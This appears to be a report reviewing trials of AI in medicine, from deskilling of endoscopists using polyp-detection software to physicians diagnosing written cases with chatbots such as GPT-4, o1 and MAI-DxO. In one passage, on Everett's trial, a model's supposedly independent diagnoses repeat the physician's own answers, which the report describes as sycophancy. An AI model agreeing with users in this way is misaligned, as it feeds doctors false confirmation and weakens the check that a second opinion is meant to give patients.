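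Budzyń and colleagues suspect that endoscopists who get used to the software become less focused and less motivated when it is off. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and one on mammography in which detection fell when readers expected AI support. The endoscopists averaged almost 28 years' experience, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months how to recognize an adenoma. If AI caused the fall in their adenoma detection, a lapse in attention is a more plausible explanation than a loss of knowledge. Such a lapse would differ from the errors in Vicente and Matute's laboratory experiments, where people seem to have learned a wrong rule from the model.

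The finding would also matter for other trials, because it matches the pattern Wang and Baiocchi warn about. On the later dates alone, AI seemed to raise detection, but the detection rates with and without it were both below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues argue that earlier colonoscopy trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in this way. MASAI could share this weakness, because the same sixteen radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read.

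### Other explanations for the fall

This argument holds only if the endoscopists' detection rate would have stayed at 28.4% without AI. But Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, weeks after the software arrived. The centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

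The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. They were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The adjustment accounts for both age and sex, but the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients. If people from the waiting list had less urgent symptoms or were at lower risk for some other reason, the adjustment would not correct for that.

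Busier endoscopists might also have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the endoscopists spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their searching. However, the count leaves out the screening colonoscopies that had stopped, so the total workload may have risen much less than the count did.

The AI-assisted colonoscopies offer a rough test of whether the patients had changed. If they had, detection should have fallen with AI as well. The rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the unaided rate before AI, though not significantly. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which this software raised detection by about a fifth. Adding a fifth to the later unaided rate of 22.4% gives 26.9%, close to the observed rate with AI. A helpful model and patients with fewer adenomas would therefore explain all three rates. Deskilling could explain them too, but only if the endoscopists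 had become so inattentive that they found no more with the software than they once had without it.

Regression to the mean is a less convincing explanation of the overall fall. Rates fell most at the two centres where they were initially highest, as they would if those initial rates had been high by chance. But rates at the two centres where they were initially lowest should then have risen, and they fell slightly.

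The study gives reason to look for deskilling but can't establish that it occurred, because it didn't track detection over the same months at a centre that never received AI. It is also uncertain whether patients were harmed, because the average number of advanced adenomas, those most likely to become cancer, stayed at 0.06 per colonoscopy.

### Norwegian endoscopists after AI was removed

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after their use of AI. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, the researchers measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Mori was also an author of the Polish study.

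| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced group's gain while using AI was statistically significant. Between the first and last phases, six of the 13 endoscopists got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same, which is about what we would expect by chance.

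The Norwegian result is evidence against a large and lasting loss of skill, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once endoscopists stop using the software, which would fit a lapse in attention. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, so it could miss a decline in finding the smallest ones. The margin of error for the experienced group still includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

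AI's effect on trainees is harder to judge because they improve with practice anyway. The inexperienced endoscopists did their last colonoscopies about two years into the study, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden some harm from AI. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues (2026), cited by Pedersen and colleagues, which found no decline in detection without AI after the software was introduced. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better later performance among endoscopists who had trained with AI, but they compared only six people, too few to separate the effect of the training from differences in talent.

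## Physicians diagnosing written cases with a chatbot

Unlike software that marks polyps, a chatbot can suggest a disease the doctor had not considered. This should help most when the symptoms fit many conditions, but the suggestions depend on what the doctor types.

### Fifty physicians and six cases

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether this kind of help improves diagnosis. In November and December 2023 they recruited 50 American physicians, 26 of them fully trained and 24 still in residency. All could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. Half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus, while the other half had no LLM. The trial therefore measured what GPT-4 added to the usual resources.

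Each physician had an hour to work through up to six vignettes. The researchers chose these from 105 cases that an earlier team had used to test diagnostic software in 1994. The cases had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have memorized them. The researchers also replaced terms that would give the answer away, such as changing "livedo reticularis" to a purple, red, lacy rash.

Physicians filled in a grid for each case, and graders who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored every part of it:

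| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Up to three possible diagnoses | 1 for each plausible one |
| Findings that support each diagnosis | 0 to 2, depending on how correct they are |
| Findings that count against each diagnosis | 0 to 2, depending on how correct they are |
| Final diagnosis | 2 for the best answer, 1 for one that is plausible or not specific enough |
| Up to three next steps, such as tests | 0 to 2, depending on how correct they are |

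The final diagnosis counts for less of the score than the list of possible diagnoses. A physician who correctly diagnoses COVID-19 in the 58-year-old woman with the cough still loses points for listing no alternatives, or for listing heart failure without mentioning that a fever is evidence against it.

Physicians' median score per case was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. Goh and colleagues designed the trial to detect an 8-point difference, so it cannot rule out a smaller benefit. GPT-4 also did not clearly save time.

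The results for the final diagnosis alone are less discouraging. The odds that it was at least partly correct were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4 (margin of error 0.9 to 4.0). If 70% of the control group's diagnoses had met that standard, an odds ratio of 1.9 would mean 82% in the GPT-4 group (margin of error 68% to 90%). The results are therefore compatible with either a large gain in correct diagnoses or no gain.

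The researchers also gave the six cases to GPT-4 without a physician, three times each. Its median score was 92%.

### Whether doctors made the model worse

*Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), epocrates' summary of an article in *JAMA*, raises the "uncomfortable possibility" that physician supervision sometimes reduces accuracy. Goh's trial, in which the model scored 92% alone and 76% with a doctor, is weak evidence for this, mainly because the physicians may never have seen the answers that scored 92%.

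The researchers wrote the prompt that produced those answers. They refined it according to established principles and included the whole vignette and all the questions. The physicians wrote their own prompts without training, and 29 of the 50 had never used ChatGPT or used it less than once a month. A physician who typed only a question about lacy rashes would have received a much less useful reply than the researchers. All 22 physicians whose chat logs survived used GPT-4, but this does not show that it gave them the right diagnosis.

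A physician under-relies on GPT-4 if she rejects a correct diagnosis it gave her. If she never described the case well enough to get that diagnosis, the problem is how she used the chatbot, and trusting it more would not have helped. Goh and colleagues could distinguish these explanations by scoring the chatbot's replies in the logs on the same grid. They suggest training physicians in prompting or building prompts into hospital software, but either would help only with the second problem.

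The grid also favours an LLM, which can fill in every box within seconds. A physician with about ten minutes per case may know three findings that count against heart failure but write down only one. Some of the 16-point gap between GPT-4 and the physicians who used it could therefore come from how much each wrote.

The comparison is also statistically weak. It was a secondary, exploratory analysis, and GPT-4's 18 answers came from running only six cases three times each. GPT-4 scored 16 points higher than the control group after adjustment, with a confidence interval of 2 to 30 points. Goh and colleagues give no confidence interval for its lead over the physicians who used it, and the claim about supervision depends on that comparison.

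A later test on the same six cases shows how little can be concluded from them. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the cases to o1-preview, a model OpenAI released in September 2024. It scored 97%, about 20 points above the original control group after adjustment, but this lead was not statistically significant, even though GPT-4's smaller lead had been. Brodeur's team ran o1-preview only once per case, which probably widened the margin of error.

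The randomized comparison suggests that access to GPT-4 did little to improve the physicians' scores, although the model could answer the same cases very well when someone prompted it skillfully.

### Management decisions, where GPT-4 helped

Much of the same team ran a second trial between November 2023 and April 2024, again with GPT-4. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) asked 92 physicians what they would do for the patients in five vignettes. For a 72-year-old who had developed an irregular heartbeat after gallbladder surgery, physicians had to choose tests, decide whether to prescribe a blood thinner and plan the follow-up. They received each case in stages and could not change earlier answers.

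| | Usual resources | Usual resources and GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis trial (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management trial (mean score) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |

Expert panels in the management trial gave points for every reasonable answer they could think of. Hardly anyone would mention them all, so the low scores do not mean that the care was poor. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it after adjustment (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case.

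In this trial, GPT-4 alone scored only 8 points higher than the control group, compared with 18 in the diagnosis trial. Yet the physicians who used it scored about 7 points higher than the control group, compared with 2 in the diagnosis trial. One possible reason is that a doctor can add a suggestion about management to her own plan, but has to give up her own final diagnosis to benefit from a better one. For example, if she intends to prescribe a blood thinner and GPT-4 mentions a heart monitor, she can write down both.

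The scoring rewarded such additions because it did not deduct points for wrong answers. Each extra 100 characters was associated with about 0.3 more points, and adjusting for length reduced GPT-4's benefit from 6.5 points to 3.7. That adjustment may go too far, since a doctor whom GPT-4 reminds of something important will write a longer answer. A single reviewer, who did not know which answers were written with GPT-4, judged 7.7% of those answers and 7.5% of the others capable of severe harm, so the extra material does not seem to have been dangerous.

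The contrast between diagnosis and management may also be partly due to chance. Some questions in the management trial were about diagnosis, and GPT-4 raised scores on those questions by 12 points, about twice as much as on the management questions. If the two trials' scales are comparable, their overall effects differ by 4.5 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so chance could explain the difference.

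In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield suggests that physicians may have deferred to GPT-4 without realizing it, which would explain why they scored about the same as the model. Similar averages are weak evidence of this, because physicians who combined some of their own good ideas with some of GPT-4's could have reached the same total. The margin of error is also wide enough that physicians could have scored anywhere from 9 points below the model to 7 points above it. To detect deference, researchers would have to check whether physicians repeated GPT-4's mistakes.

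### A certified chatbot in rheumatology

Unlike ChatGPT, which is a general product, Prof. Valmed is an LLM-based tool for physicians. Since March 2025 it has carried the CE mark, which allows its sale for medical use in the European Union. It is retrieval-augmented, so it looks up relevant documents before answering. A randomized trial of the tool ran from October 2025 to February 2026, according to Philipps University Marburg's registration, *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*.

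MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a trial with 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists. They diagnosed three patients from published case reports, all with rare diseases, and could name up to three possible diagnoses for each. Johannes Knitza and colleagues have released the results as a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The MedPage Today article does not name the LLM inside the chatbot.

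| | First diagnosis correct | Any of the three correct | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual methods | 35.0% | 39.2% | 206 seconds |
| With Prof. Valmed | 33.3% | 49.2% | 94 seconds |
| Prof. Valmed alone | 33.3% | 47.6% | not reported |

Physicians with the tool took less than half as long but were no more accurate. The 10-point difference in the middle column could easily be due to chance.

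The result resembles that of Goh's diagnosis trial but probably has another cause. In Goh's trial, GPT-4 alone was much more accurate than the control group, but the physicians who used it did not gain that advantage. Prof. Valmed alone was only about as accurate as physicians using their own methods, so physicians who always followed it would not have improved. They would also have had to recognize its errors, but Knitza and colleagues report substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance. The study covered only three diseases, however, and with three others the tool might have been clearly better or worse than the physicians.

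Physicians in the Prof. Valmed group also gave a diagnosis before consulting the tool. After they used it, their accuracy rose from 22% to 33% and their average confidence from 39% to 57%. The control group did just as well with its usual resources, so the gain in accuracy does not show that the tool was better than those resources.

The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 17 points to 24. The control group was overconfident too, so the tool did not create the overconfidence. Still, a physician who reaches an answer in half the time and feels surer of it may be less inclined to order another test or refer the patient. That could delay the correct diagnosis, which would outweigh the two minutes saved. *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* notes that late diagnosis is common in rheumatology and can postpone effective treatment.

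A trial with medical students, which Knitza also worked on, had nearly the opposite result. *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025) reports that students with an LLM were more accurate than either the LLM alone or students with conventional resources, which is complementary performance. They also took much longer, 505 seconds per case compared with 287 for the control group. They may have used the extra time to check the model's suggestions against the case, but students also know less rheumatology than physicians, so they have more to gain from any help.

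### A model alone with emergency patients

Besides vignettes, Brodeur and colleagues used the records of 76 real patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They gave the same text to o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, and to two experienced specialists in internal medicine. The model and the specialists could each list up to five diagnoses. The table gives the share of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

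| Stage of care | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 diagnosed 51 patients correctly, while the two physicians diagnosed 42 and 38 correctly. By admission, the first physician was right about almost as many patients as o1. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences only at the first two stages.

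A strength of the design is that the graders almost never knew whether a list came from a person or a model. But they gave the same score to only 54% of the lists before discussing their disagreements. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues report in their 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, that the same two graders had also decided each patient's true diagnosis by reading the full record.

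According to the preprint, the triage notes included the nurse's presumptive diagnosis, the next set included the emergency physician's reasoning, and the last included the admitting doctor's assessment and plan. So o1 partly built on the work of clinicians who had examined the patient. This gave it no advantage over the two physicians, who read the same notes, but it could do worse in a setting where nobody had taken a good history. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey says in the Science Media Centre article that the task was to give a second opinion from text, which is much narrower than emergency care.

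The researchers selected only patients admitted to the hospital, so they could not test how often o1 would suggest a serious disease in someone well enough to go home. The scoring would not have revealed this either, because a list with one right diagnosis and four alarming wrong ones counts as a success. Each wrong suggestion could lead to a needless scan. Xing adds that the study does not analyse which patients o1 failed on, so its errors might be concentrated among old people or those who speak little English.

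The claim in the paper's abstract that the LLM outperformed physicians in all experiments is too strong. On another set of cases, o1-preview did not include significantly more must-not-miss diagnoses than physicians did, and its lead on Goh's six cases was not significant. It did very well on 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, listing the correct diagnosis in 78% of them. Its accuracy was 80% on cases from before its training data ended and 74% on later ones. The difference was not significant, so memorization probably explains little of the result.

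### Microsoft's orchestrator and its physician comparators

Both o1 and the physicians had to work with the information already in the record. In practice, much of a doctor's skill lies in deciding what to ask and which tests to order. In the Microsoft preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built a test of this skill from 304 *New England Journal* cases. The diagnostician starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and eventually commits to one diagnosis. A separate LLM holds the case file and reveals only what the diagnostician requests. If a requested test result is not in the file, this LLM invents a plausible one, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant.

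Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one LLM play five doctors on a panel. One ranks the possible diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to unnecessary expense, and the last checks the panel's work for consistency. The main results come from running the system with o3, a later OpenAI model than o1.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the panel, o3 treated antibiotic poisoning as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in the hospital, asked about hand sanitizer, and confirmed the diagnosis with tests, at a total cost of $795.

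| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 and a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the lead over physicians comes from o3 itself. The panel mainly cut the cost, by more than two thirds at a similar level of accuracy.

The 19.9% figure is a poor estimate of what doctors achieve, because the physicians in Microsoft's study could not use search engines, LLMs or any other online source of medical information. Nori and colleagues had a good reason for this rule, since a search could have turned up the published case and its answer. But doctors normally have Google and UpToDate, as Goh's control group did, while Microsoft's physicians had to rely on memory for some of the hardest cases in medicine.

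All 21 physicians were also generalists, 17 of them in primary care. For many of these patients, they would ordinarily suspect a type of disease and refer the patient to a specialist for the final diagnosis. They averaged 36 cases each at about 12 minutes per case, about seven hours in all, without a colleague to consult. Nori and colleagues acknowledge most of this and ask whether it is fairer to compare such a system with one physician or with a whole hospital team, but they did not test a team.

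The physicians attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the table's figures for the models cover all 304. This does not explain the gap between physicians and models, since the models tended to do better on those 56. A more serious limitation is that every patient had a condition worth publishing. A system that often suggests rare diseases will score well on such cases, but in a general practice it could lead to tests for many healthy people. The researchers had no healthy patients, so they could not measure false alarms.

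### Better models and the same doctors

The models in these studies were no longer new when the results appeared. Brodeur and colleagues note that o3 had already replaced o1-preview by then. Newer models can score much higher than older ones. On the five management cases where GPT-4 had a median score of 42%, o1-preview scored 89%, although different physicians graded o1-preview's answers, which were not mixed with physicians' answers as GPT-4's had been.

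A better model should help a doctor who uses it, but her mistakes in overruling it also reduce her accuracy more. The clinician in the worked example at the start of the report scored about 3 points below a model that was 90% accurate. If she used a 95% accurate model in the same way, her accuracy would be 89.4%, almost 6 points below the model's. To match the better model while still catching 40% of its errors, she would have to accept nearly 98% of its correct answers.

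Neither Brodeur nor Nori let physicians see the model's answers, so we don't know how well physicians would use o1 or MAI-DxO. Their results show how much a doctor might gain from a recent model. In Goh's diagnosis trial, physicians achieved only about a ninth of the possible gain.

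## Training and workflow as remedies for poor reliance on chatbots

In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by only about two points, and most of those physicians had little experience with chatbots. Researchers have since tried to improve on this result by training physicians to use an LLM and by designing software that takes less skill to use.

### Twenty hours of training

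Every participant in a randomized trial in Pakistan, led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), first took a course on AI. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), required at least 10 hours of training in using ChatGPT, writing prompts and evaluating the output. LUMS says the course lasted 20 hours and covered how to recognize the AI's mistakes.

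After the course, half of the physicians could use OpenAI's GPT-4o as well as conventional resources, while the other half had only the conventional resources. They had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes. Experts graded the answers much as in Goh's trial. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, the trial's preprint, gives results for the 58 physicians who finished:

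| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 42.6% | 635 seconds |
| Conventional resources and GPT-4o | 71.4% | 604 seconds |

After adjustment, physicians who used GPT-4o scored 27.5 percentage points higher than those who did not (confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2) and took about the same time. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. Using GPT-4o therefore closed about 70% of the gap between physicians without it and GPT-4o alone, compared with about 11% in Goh's trial.

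The preprint concludes that physicians critically need AI education. But both groups had taken the course, so the trial measured how much GPT-4o helps trained physicians, not how much the training helps. Comparing the result with Goh's doesn't isolate the effect of training either, because the model was newer and the physicians were different. The control group also scored far lower than Goh's, which had a median of 74%. Stricter grading may explain some of that gap, but physicians who miss more have more to gain from the same advice. The control group may also have tried less hard because they had just spent 20 hours learning to use a tool that the researchers then withheld. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to give GPT-4o to all the physicians and train a random half.

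According to LUMS, physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases. Qazi says these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seems to have missed. Some physicians probably added something of their own, but an LLM can give different answers to the same case, so a physician who copied a good answer could outscore the model's separately graded attempt without catching any mistake.

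### Trained physicians and planted errors

In a second trial, between June and August 2025, Qazi's team tested trained physicians with wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* examines whether such physicians are vulnerable to this bias when they can choose whether to use the LLM. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course. One group had access to error-free recommendations from GPT-4o. For the other group, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

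About 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians in the group with flawed recommendations had significantly lower diagnostic reasoning scores. A lower score does not always mean a wrong diagnosis, because the score covers more than the final diagnosis, which the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, lists as a separate outcome.

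An average over all six cases also understates the effect of the errors, because half of the recommendations were sound and about 30% of the physicians did not consult ChatGPT. If the two groups did equally well wherever they saw no errors, each point lost on average corresponds to two points lost on the cases with flawed recommendations, and to almost three on those cases among the physicians who consulted ChatGPT.

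As in Gaube's experiment, no group worked without advice, so the trial can't show whether the physicians would have done better on the flawed cases by themselves.

Choosing when to consult the model evidently did not protect the physicians in the trial. A physician is most likely to ask for help when she is unsure of the diagnosis, which is also when she is least able to recognize a wrong answer. NEJM Clinician describes the danger as a "fluency trap", in which errors sound plausible because the text is well written. That may be right, but the trial did not test whether physicians would accept the same errors in clumsier prose. Sánchez also finds it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

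### Using good advice and rejecting bad advice

A single change in behaviour could produce both large gains from good advice and losses from bad advice. Suppose a physician is right 45% of the time unaided, whether or not the model gets the case right, and the model is right 85% of the time. Suppose also that she can't tell good advice from bad, so she follows both equally often.

| Share of cases in which she follows the model | Her accuracy when it is right | Her accuracy when it is wrong | Overall accuracy |
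|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 20% | 56% | 36% | 53% |
| 80% | 89% | 9% | 77% |

A course that only made her more willing to use the model could move her from the second row to the third. Her overall accuracy would rise by 24 points, but she would make many more errors when the advice was wrong. If the course also taught her to recognize the model's errors, her accuracy in the third column would rise instead.

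Neither of Qazi's trials included untrained physicians, so they can't show whether the training helped physicians use good advice, reject bad advice, both or neither. The second trial does show that physicians are still vulnerable to the AI's mistakes after 20 hours of instruction, including how to spot them. There is also little evidence on teaching earlier in a medical career. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise that gave second-year medical students a lecture on AI's limits and a chatbot to practise on, and reports that evaluation of automation bias at that stage is limited.

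### A traffic light for each recommendation

Another approach is to show physicians which recommendations deserve suspicion. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1 in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June. The physicians could again choose whether to consult the six recommendations, three of which contained planted errors.

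*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* compares two equal groups of physicians. One group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The rating was the average from three LLMs of different families. The physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

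The traffic-light rating probably helped physicians more than the benchmark figure did, although the trial tested them only together. Physicians can use the rating to decide which recommendations to doubt, provided that it is lower when the advice is wrong. The benchmark figure is the same for every case, like the general warnings that did little to help Vicente and Matute's participants while they were using the model. It can only make physicians more or less trusting overall.

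That condition is easier to meet with planted errors than with real ones. The researchers inserted the errors into the recommendations, so other LLMs were not especially likely to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake on a difficult case, models trained on similar text may make the same mistake and rate the recommendation highly. A green light next to a wrong diagnosis could then do more harm than no light.

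The benefit would also be smaller in practice because serious errors should be much rarer than one case in two. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 15 points on each. With a model that made such errors in 5% of cases, the same improvement would add less than 1 point to the overall score. Unnecessary red or amber lights would cancel that gain if they lowered physicians' scores on the other 95% of cases by 0.8 points.

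### Two orders of consultation

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, changed how physicians and GPT-4 exchange suggestions. They gave the model a long set of standing instructions so that physicians did not have to write their own prompts. For each case, the model listed five possible diagnoses, in order of likelihood, and seven next steps. It could then combine the physician's diagnoses and its own in a table, with a comment on the evidence for each.

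For the 58-year-old woman with the cough, the physician might propose COVID-19 and heart failure, while the model might propose COVID-19 and a blood clot in the lung. The synthesis would say that both proposed COVID-19, only the physician proposed heart failure, and only the model proposed a clot. It might add that the patient's fever counts against heart failure. The physician could then question the model about these points before submitting her answers.

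The trial took place between December 2024 and January 2025, with 70 American physicians and the same six vignettes and scoring as Goh's trial. It compared two orders:

- **Physician first (43 physicians).** They wrote down their answers using conventional resources, then pasted them into the chatbot with the vignette. The model gave its analysis and the synthesis, and they had to either revise their answers or keep them.
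- **Model first (27 physicians).** They pasted in only the vignette and read the model's analysis before answering. The synthesis was available afterwards but optional.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources (first answers of the physician-first group) | 75% |
| Physician first, final answers | 82% |
| Model first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87–90% |

The paper reports the model's score as 90% in the abstract, 87% in the results, and a median of 89.5% in the discussion. Neither group's score differed significantly from the model's, but the model's score is based on only 30 answers. The 3-point difference between the two orders was also not significant.

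Physicians scored significantly higher with the model in either order than with conventional resources. As in the COVID-19 reader studies, the physician-first group always answered first without the model, so some of its 7-point gain could come from a second look at the case. These physicians might also have put less effort into their first answers because they knew the model would check their work, but this seems unlikely to have mattered much, since their average of 75% was close to the median of 74% in Goh's control group.

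The model-first group avoided the problem of the second look and gained about 10 points. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over Goh's trial to tailoring the LLM for collaboration, since the model alone did about as well in both trials. But a facilitator had also shown every participant how to paste the whole vignette into the chatbot. This alone would have solved what may have been the main problem in Goh's trial, that physicians described the cases poorly. The participants were also more used to AI. Only about 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in Goh's trial.

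The synthesis may have contributed little. Physicians did at least as well when it was optional as when they saw it automatically, and the software failed to display it in 10% of the physician-first cases. A third group given ordinary ChatGPT and told to paste in the full case would have shown whether the custom software was necessary.

### When the model repeats the physician

In the physician-first order, the model received the physician's answers along with the vignette and instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. The facilitator noticed signs in the transcripts that the model was not doing so, and the researchers compared a sample of 29 cases from each group, matched by vignette.

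In 14 of the 29 physician-first cases (48%), the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. When the model had seen only the vignette, its list included all three of a physician's diagnoses for that vignette in one of 29 cases (3%). The recommended next steps also overlapped completely more often in the physician-first cases (52% compared with 24%).

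The sample covered only two of the six vignettes, and the researchers planned this analysis after seeing the transcripts. Still, a difference of 14 cases to one is hard to dismiss. Everett and colleagues connect the difference with sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with their users, which training on human preferences can encourage. An LLM also generates its answer from all the text it receives, so telling it to ignore part of that text does not reliably prevent that part from affecting the answer.

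A model's agreement with a physician is less informative if the model copies her diagnosis. Suppose a physician's leading diagnosis is right 60% of the time, and an independent model lists that diagnosis 90% of the time when it is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. If the model lists her diagnosis, the chance that she is right rises to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12), or 82%. If the model also adds her diagnosis half of the time when it would otherwise have left it out, the 90% and 30% become 95% and 65%, and agreement raises her chance of being right only to 69%.

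When the model omits a physician's diagnosis, she is right only 18% of the time in both versions, so the omission is as strong a warning as before. But it now occurs in 17% of cases instead of 34%. A physician who doesn't know that the model copies her diagnoses will therefore miss half of the warnings and trust its agreement too much. The synthesis could make this worse by listing a diagnosis as having come from both her and the model.

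Physicians' input can also help a model. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions*, a trade article on a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues, reports that pooled answers from clinicians improved how models ranked diagnoses. Pooling matters because several clinicians are less likely to all make the same mistake than one is to make it. The improved ranking is useful even if the model is no longer independent, as long as nobody counts its agreement with the clinicians as a second opinion.

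### Who should go first

Sánchez advises physicians to form their own view before consulting the model, but in Everett's study the model-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the physician-first group on the final diagnosis and next steps (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The interval should probably be wider, because the researchers used a t-test that treats each case as independent, although each physician completed several. They also randomized sessions of up to five physicians instead of individuals.

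If the difference is real, anchoring may explain it. The model scored well above unaided physicians on these vignettes, so moving towards its answers would have raised the physicians' average. It would have lowered their average if the answers had been wrong, as in Qazi's second trial. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their comparison gives little evidence about which order better protects patients from a bad recommendation.

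Committing to an answer can also anchor physicians on their own view. In the physician-first group, scores for practical decisions rose after physicians saw the model's analysis in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Since 61 of the first answers already had full marks, at least 22 of the unchanged scores had room to improve. Some of these physicians may have been attached to their first answers, while others may have found that the model merely repeated what they had written.

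The 12 scores that fell show that the model's output can lead a physician to abandon a better answer, although more than four times as many rose. A hospital that used the physician-first order could also count how often physicians changed their answers and compare those changes with the eventual diagnoses.

Physicians can still catch errors when the model answers first. One participant noticed that the model had wrongly reported a fever in a patient whose recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F. The model accepted the correction at once. This was helpful because the physician was right, but a model that tends to agree might accept a mistaken correction just as readily.

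The order is less clear in a real consultation, where the physician forms her opinion while still asking questions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a 2026 randomized simulation in which an AI listened and made suggestions during the conversation, and it reports a sign of overreliance there too. An early suggestion can influence which questions the physician asks, and therefore what evidence she and the AI will have.

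At least for written cases, software could keep the physician's and the model's opinions independent. The physician would record her answer, the model would analyse the vignette in a separate conversation without seeing that answer, and the software would then compare the two. Everett and colleagues intended their physician-first order to work roughly like this, but they relied on an instruction to keep the model independent. So their trial didn't test whether two independent opinions would work better than showing the physician the model's answer first.

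## Members of the public judging symptoms with a chatbot

A patient at home has to write up her own case for the chatbot, usually without the fixed questions of a symptom app, whereas Everett's physicians only had to paste in a finished one. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a proposed test for medical chatbots, cites a survey by the health research organisation KFF in which 41% of people who asked AI about their health said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a clinician. Advice on how urgently to seek care (triage) may matter more to these users than the name of the disease.

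### Ten scenarios, three chatbots and a control group

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 1,298 UK adults, run from August to October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and emergencies, from a cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). The doctors included details unrelated to the illness so that participants had to work out what mattered.

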